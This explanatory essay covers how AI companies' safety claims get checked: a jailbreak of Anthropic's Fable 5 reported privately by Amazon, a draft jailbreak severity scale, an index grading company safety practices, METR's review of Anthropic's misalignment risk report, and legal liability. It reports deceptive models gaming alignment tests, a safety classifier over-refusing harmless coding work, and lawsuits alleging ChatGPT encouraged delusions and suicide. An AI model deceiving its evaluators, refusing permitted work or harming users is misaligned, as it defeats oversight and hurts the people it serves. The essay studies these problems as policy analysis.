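Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognize what Amazon's researchers had done. It reported that Fable 5 now blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and covers only this technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic can close the account of someone who keeps trying.

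Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. If 100 out of a million coding requests used the technique, a classifier that stopped 99 of them and wrongly stopped an extra 1% of the rest would block about 10,000 more harmless requests. AWS warns developers in its Fable 5 documentation that refusals are "materially higher than on previous Claude models."

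Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's account supports her prediction, since the company maintained that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work. If so, the new classifier did little for security and mainly helped get the model back on sale. Amy Herzog, the security chief of AWS, took a more favorable view in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, writing that the new safeguards kept the model useful without giving adversaries "significant new security capabilities." Her team had helped improve the safeguards, and Amazon was about to resume selling Fable 5.

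When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. They may have decided that the new classifier solved a real problem, or that the problem had always been small.

### A scale for jailbreaks

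Companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. On June 30, Anthropic proposed a method it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that they modeled it on the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws.

Once Fable 5 was back, Anthropic published a fuller draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. The assessor scores four aspects of a jailbreak and adds up the scores to get a level. The assessor may then raise the level, for example if no fix is possible soon, but may not lower it. Here is how Amazon's technique might score from the public descriptions:

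| Aspect | What scores high | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gained | Help that even experts could not get from existing tools | Zero by Anthropic's comparison, high if officials were right |
| Breadth | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Above zero, since it exposed flaws in several programs |
| Ease of use | Takes little skill or effort | Probably low to middling, since Moussouris describes several manual steps |
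| Discoverability | Already public or easy to find | Low while Amazon kept it private, higher once people discussed it publicly |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gained is rated CJS-0, or informational, regardless of the other three aspects. Anthropic's evidence would put Amazon's technique at that level, while the administration thought it was much worse. The scale would not have ended the argument, but both sides would have known to test for capability gained first.

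The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw first would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

That makes sense for a single jailbreak, but less so when every company's models improve together. If three companies release equally powerful models with equally weak safeguards, each can point to the other two, and all three jailbreaks might score zero even though attackers could do far more than a year earlier. Jassy's reported worry about all the leading models was about this kind of shared risk, which the scale doesn't measure. Tar ratings for cigarettes missed a shared hazard in much the same way.

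It also matters who scores a jailbreak's severity. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that AI companies have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. CNAS proposed a different four-part scale, under which CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before deciding how to respond. Officials could then have answered the baseline question themselves.

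In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed Anthropic's scale and urged other developers to join the work. Anthropic had called its text an early draft and does not appear to have published a later version. The company also opened a channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a secrecy agreement and may publish the findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The company does not pay for reports.

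### Warning the government in private

The shutdown came little more than a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent, a far faster response than the Food and Drug Administration's to Vioxx. If criminals had been able to use the bypass to reach Mythos's full abilities, acting that quickly could have prevented serious harm, and a public warning could have helped them find the bypass.

Security researchers have long combined secrecy with scrutiny by reporting a flaw privately to the company, giving it a few months to make repairs, and then publishing their findings. Amazon also began by telling Anthropic, but it never published its findings.

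Amazon also risked less embarrassment than a public accuser would have, because the public still does not know exactly what Jassy told Bessent or what the other companies said. Anthropic had to answer the government's claims without, by Anthropic's account, seeing the evidence in writing. Reporters relied on sources who had a stake in the dispute and could choose what to reveal. The Next Web suggested that the episode had given AI companies a new way to attack one another. Even if Amazon acted in good faith, another company might make a similar call in bad faith.

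Private warnings also favor companies that can reach senior officials. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that xAI's model gave step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Amazon's finding seems to have been much less serious, yet the government's response cut off a model that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use.

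Officials could allow more scrutiny and still act almost as quickly by giving the accused company and an independent tester the written evidence on the day they act. They could then publish a summary once the company has fixed the problem. In this case, a summary could have listed how many flaws Fable 5 found, how hard they were to find and how other models did on the same code, without revealing the technique. Neither Amazon nor the Commerce Department appears to have published such a summary.

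## Who can check an AI company's safety claims

The public cannot examine a private finding like Amazon's, so it depends on others to judge AI companies. By late 2026, one institute was publishing safety grades for the main companies, and an outside group had reviewed Anthropic's account of its own risks. Prosecutors and investors could also take a company to court over what it said.

### A report card for nine companies

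The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on their safety practices. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and how it treats whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

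| Company | Overall | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D− | F |

"Existential safety" here means how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

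OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04, which the letter grades don't show. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on the order of the companies. Each area counts for one sixth of the overall grade, but the experts chose how much weight to give each indicator within an area. If they weighted the indicators within each area evenly, each of the four on governance would count for 1/24 of the overall grade and each of the ten on information sharing for only 1/60.

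The evidence came mostly from public documents, many of them the companies' own, and had a cutoff of June 3, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5. The institute also sent a 35-question survey, which xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return. It says it cannot verify what companies tell it and "must assume official reports are truthful." It also has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. A company that does careful work in private could therefore get a worse grade than one that describes mediocre work well.

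Some of the indicators measure agreement with the institute more than safety. One gives companies credit for answering its survey, and another for endorsing a statement the institute organized in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could oppose that ban and still run its products responsibly.

Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral, which ranked last, objected that the index penalizes open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That might explain some of its low marks, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published a full safety framework, which the institute urged it to do.

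Anthropic could truthfully advertise that it ranked first for safety. Many readers would take this to mean that Claude is safe, although the experts mainly graded the company's practices and gave it a C+. OpenAI could advertise that it led in risk assessment, although it got the same C+ as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lorillard advertised Old Gold's ranking in much the same way in 1942.

### METR reviews Anthropic's risk report

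METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has seen evidence about Anthropic that the institute could not see. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low." It also disclosed a gap in a safety filter that it had not noticed for eleven months. Companies rarely gain customers by admitting such problems, so these admissions are more credible than the reassuring statements.

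Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment Anthropic has not noticed is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if these judgments were wrong. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and they were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

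A conclusion can be right even if the argument for it is weak. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is the chance that a model is badly misaligned multiplied by the chance that such a model could cause one. With invented numbers:

| Model | Chance it is badly misaligned | Chance it could then cause a catastrophe | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| A stronger one, no better aligned | 20% | 10% | 2% |
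| A stronger one that is probably well aligned | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

A company can correctly say that a model with weak capabilities poses little risk without knowing whether the model is well aligned. But if the company's next model is much more capable, the risk could rise a hundredfold even if the model's aims stay the same. The reason for a low rating matters as much as the rating, because a rating based on weak capabilities no longer applies once those capabilities improve.

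METR had reached a similar conclusion in May about an earlier report, in which Anthropic put the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research at "very low." Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey, but METR (2026) found the sample too small and the answer choices too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because the rating was supported by its own tests and by the absence of any public report of the model automating a major field.

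### How much METR could see and publish

The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewer saw and who controlled the text. METR disclosed its terms, which changed during the autumn:

| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1 before release, September | Anthropic's answers and test scores, plus ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit it |
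| Review of misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November | Extensive private data | Could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had |

METR (2026) did the September test without pay. In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that were missing from the public report. These examples made Anthropic's monitoring of its models seem weaker than an outsider would have judged from the public evidence alone.

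The November work gave METR the most access, but the public could check little of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, and readers can't tell how much each mattered.

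METR could still publish its main conclusions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

One of Anthropic's public statements shows why access matters. In August the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement may have been literally true, but its readers could not have known how close to two the estimate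 was or how unsure Anthropic was about it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Dario Amodei had compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access.

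The ties are a reason for caution, though METR has published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. A bigger limitation is that METR can report that a threshold may have been crossed but can't make Anthropic act. The British government's tests of Mythos also depended on Anthropic's consent.

Even a reviewer with full access and legal powers would lack a reliable test for misalignment. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warns against talk of "auditing" AI companies before they make claims precise enough to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that a model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and that honest models pass a test 95% of the time while deceptive ones pass 80% of the time. A pass should then lower the estimated chance of deception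 only to about 9%.

### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

Standard tests that anyone could run on any model would make companies easier to compare, but *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that many popular safety tests mostly measured general capability. Ren and colleagues combined dozens of models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score per model, then checked how closely each safety test followed that score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the safety test ranked the models exactly as the ability score did. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment.

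A company could therefore build a more capable model, do no extra safety work, and announce a gain in safety. Calibration, or whether a model is as often right as it expects to be, shows how the choice of measure produces this. Researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower is better. Here are two models that judge their own reliability perfectly:

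| | Stated confidence | Answers right | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Weaker model | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |

Both models are equally well calibrated, but the stronger one gets a much better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated strongly with general ability, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated only weakly.

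On other tests, more capable models looked less safe. They did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, for example, because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon. A company that wants to appear safer with each release has a reason to report TruthfulQA and leave that test out.

A test can still be useful despite a high correlation. A model that gives fewer false answers about medicine is safer for patients, whether the improvement came from safety work or from better general training. But the test can't show that the company put any special effort into safety. The correlations come from models current in 2024, and newer models might give different ones.

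Dan Hendrycks, the xAI adviser who defended the company over Grok 4, co-wrote the study. His organization, the Center for AI Safety, publishes rival tests, including some that the Future of Life Institute uses in its index. So he had an interest in showing that other people's tests were flawed, but other researchers can repeat the calculation on any public model.

### OpenAI proposes a limit based on perplexity

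*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist published on November 22, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, an open measure of ability, and agree on safety limits based on it. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, or word fragment. Its loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

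OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the company uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

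On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also explained what was wrong with using loss as the measure. Companies train a model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it gets rewards for good answers and learns, among other things, to solve problems and write software. Loss measures only pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

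Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed on OpenAI's own chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A company could have stayed at a pretraining limit throughout while its products became far more capable. Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path."

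In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov considers this far from certain, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

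Kaplan also argued that loss is easy to game. One way is to change how the computer divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's losses over a whole file add up to 900:

| How the file is divided | Tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter tokens | 1,200 | 0.75 |
| Longer tokens | 1,000 | 0.90 |

The model predicts the file equally well in both cases. If the companies had agreed not to go below 0.80, the second company would be within the limit and the first would not. OpenAI changed its method of dividing text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart does not correct for the change. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the problem. But each company also tests on its own private code, and a company could raise its loss by choosing code that is harder to predict. A high loss could therefore reflect the test file, just as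 a low tar rating could reflect holes in a cigarette's filter.

Both companies had interests in the outcome. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures showed competitors where OpenAI stood, and OpenAI's willingness to give them that information makes the disclosure somewhat more credible. But a limit on pretraining would not restrict the method by which OpenAI had made most of its progress from 2023 to 2025. Anthropic had a reason not to let a competitor choose the measure. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had said it preferred to test abilities directly but had not named a specific test, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures only after OpenAI had published its own. Kaplan's main objection still holds whatever his motives, because anyone can see the problem in OpenAI's data.

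Outsiders cannot tell which company a given limit would stop first, because the two scales are not comparable. They also could not tell whether a company had reported its loss honestly. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman named an outside verifier. Altman and Brockman also wrote there that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI." Kaplan suggested putting outside evaluators inside companies, which Anthropic had already begun to do with METR. A common measure would resolve little if each company scored itself, which is also true of the proposed severity scale for jailbreaks.

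### When a misleading safety statement breaks the law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about their management of that risk. Large developers also may not misstate whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of something close to this with GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei lists Anthropic's support for the law among the things the company did for safety at a high commercial cost.

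The law is narrow. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Anthropic's rating of "low" would therefore not be illegal just because METR criticized the evidence for it, especially since METR agreed with the rating. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Only the state attorney general can sue, so a competitor can't use the law directly. The law also covers only what a company says about its own models, so Amodei's remark about DeepSeek would not be covered.

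Older consumer protection laws cover more ordinary harms. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

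These are allegations, and most attorneys general are elected officials who may benefit from suing a famous company. But a lawsuit can force OpenAI to hand over internal records, which neither the institute nor a competitor can do by asking. Those records could show what the company knew about such conversations when it called the product safe. They would be little help in judging whether ChatGPT was more dangerous than Claude or Grok, because the states don't have to prove that to win.

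### What Anthropic's stock listing adds

Since Anthropic began selling shares to the public on November 19, 2026, investors can sue it over its safety statements. If the offering's registration document contained an important false statement or misleading omission, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For statements made elsewhere, such as in a blog post, investors generally must prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result.

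A company's claim that a risk is low can be challenged even though it is partly an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration document can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. A company that called a risk low and omitted the main reasons to doubt it could be liable even if its executives sincerely believed it. Saying nothing is legally safer, since the Court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, though a half-truth can.

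These laws protect investors, not the people an AI model might hurt. Damages for a false registration document depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offering price. According to Fortune, Anthropic's shares traded at around $120 on December 4, about 45% above the offering price, so someone who had bought at that price of $83 would have had no loss to recover. Shareholders would have no reason to complain about a false safety claim that made the company more profitable if nobody discovered it. The threat of a lawsuit still gives Anthropic a reason to describe its risks more fully to investors than it would in an advertisement. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a public exchange, but the general rule against fraud also covers private share sales.

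No AI company appears to have sued a rival over a safety claim. Musk's suit against OpenAI was about its nonprofit mission. Most of the accusations have appeared in interviews, social media posts, a leaked memo and testimony, which the rules on commercial advertising mostly do not cover. A company that sued would also have to open its own files to its opponent, as the makers of Advil and Tylenol did. A competitor might want to contest OpenAI's comparative safety claim, "industry-leading", but OpenAI used the phrase in response to a lawsuit, and a court could well dismiss it as puffery.
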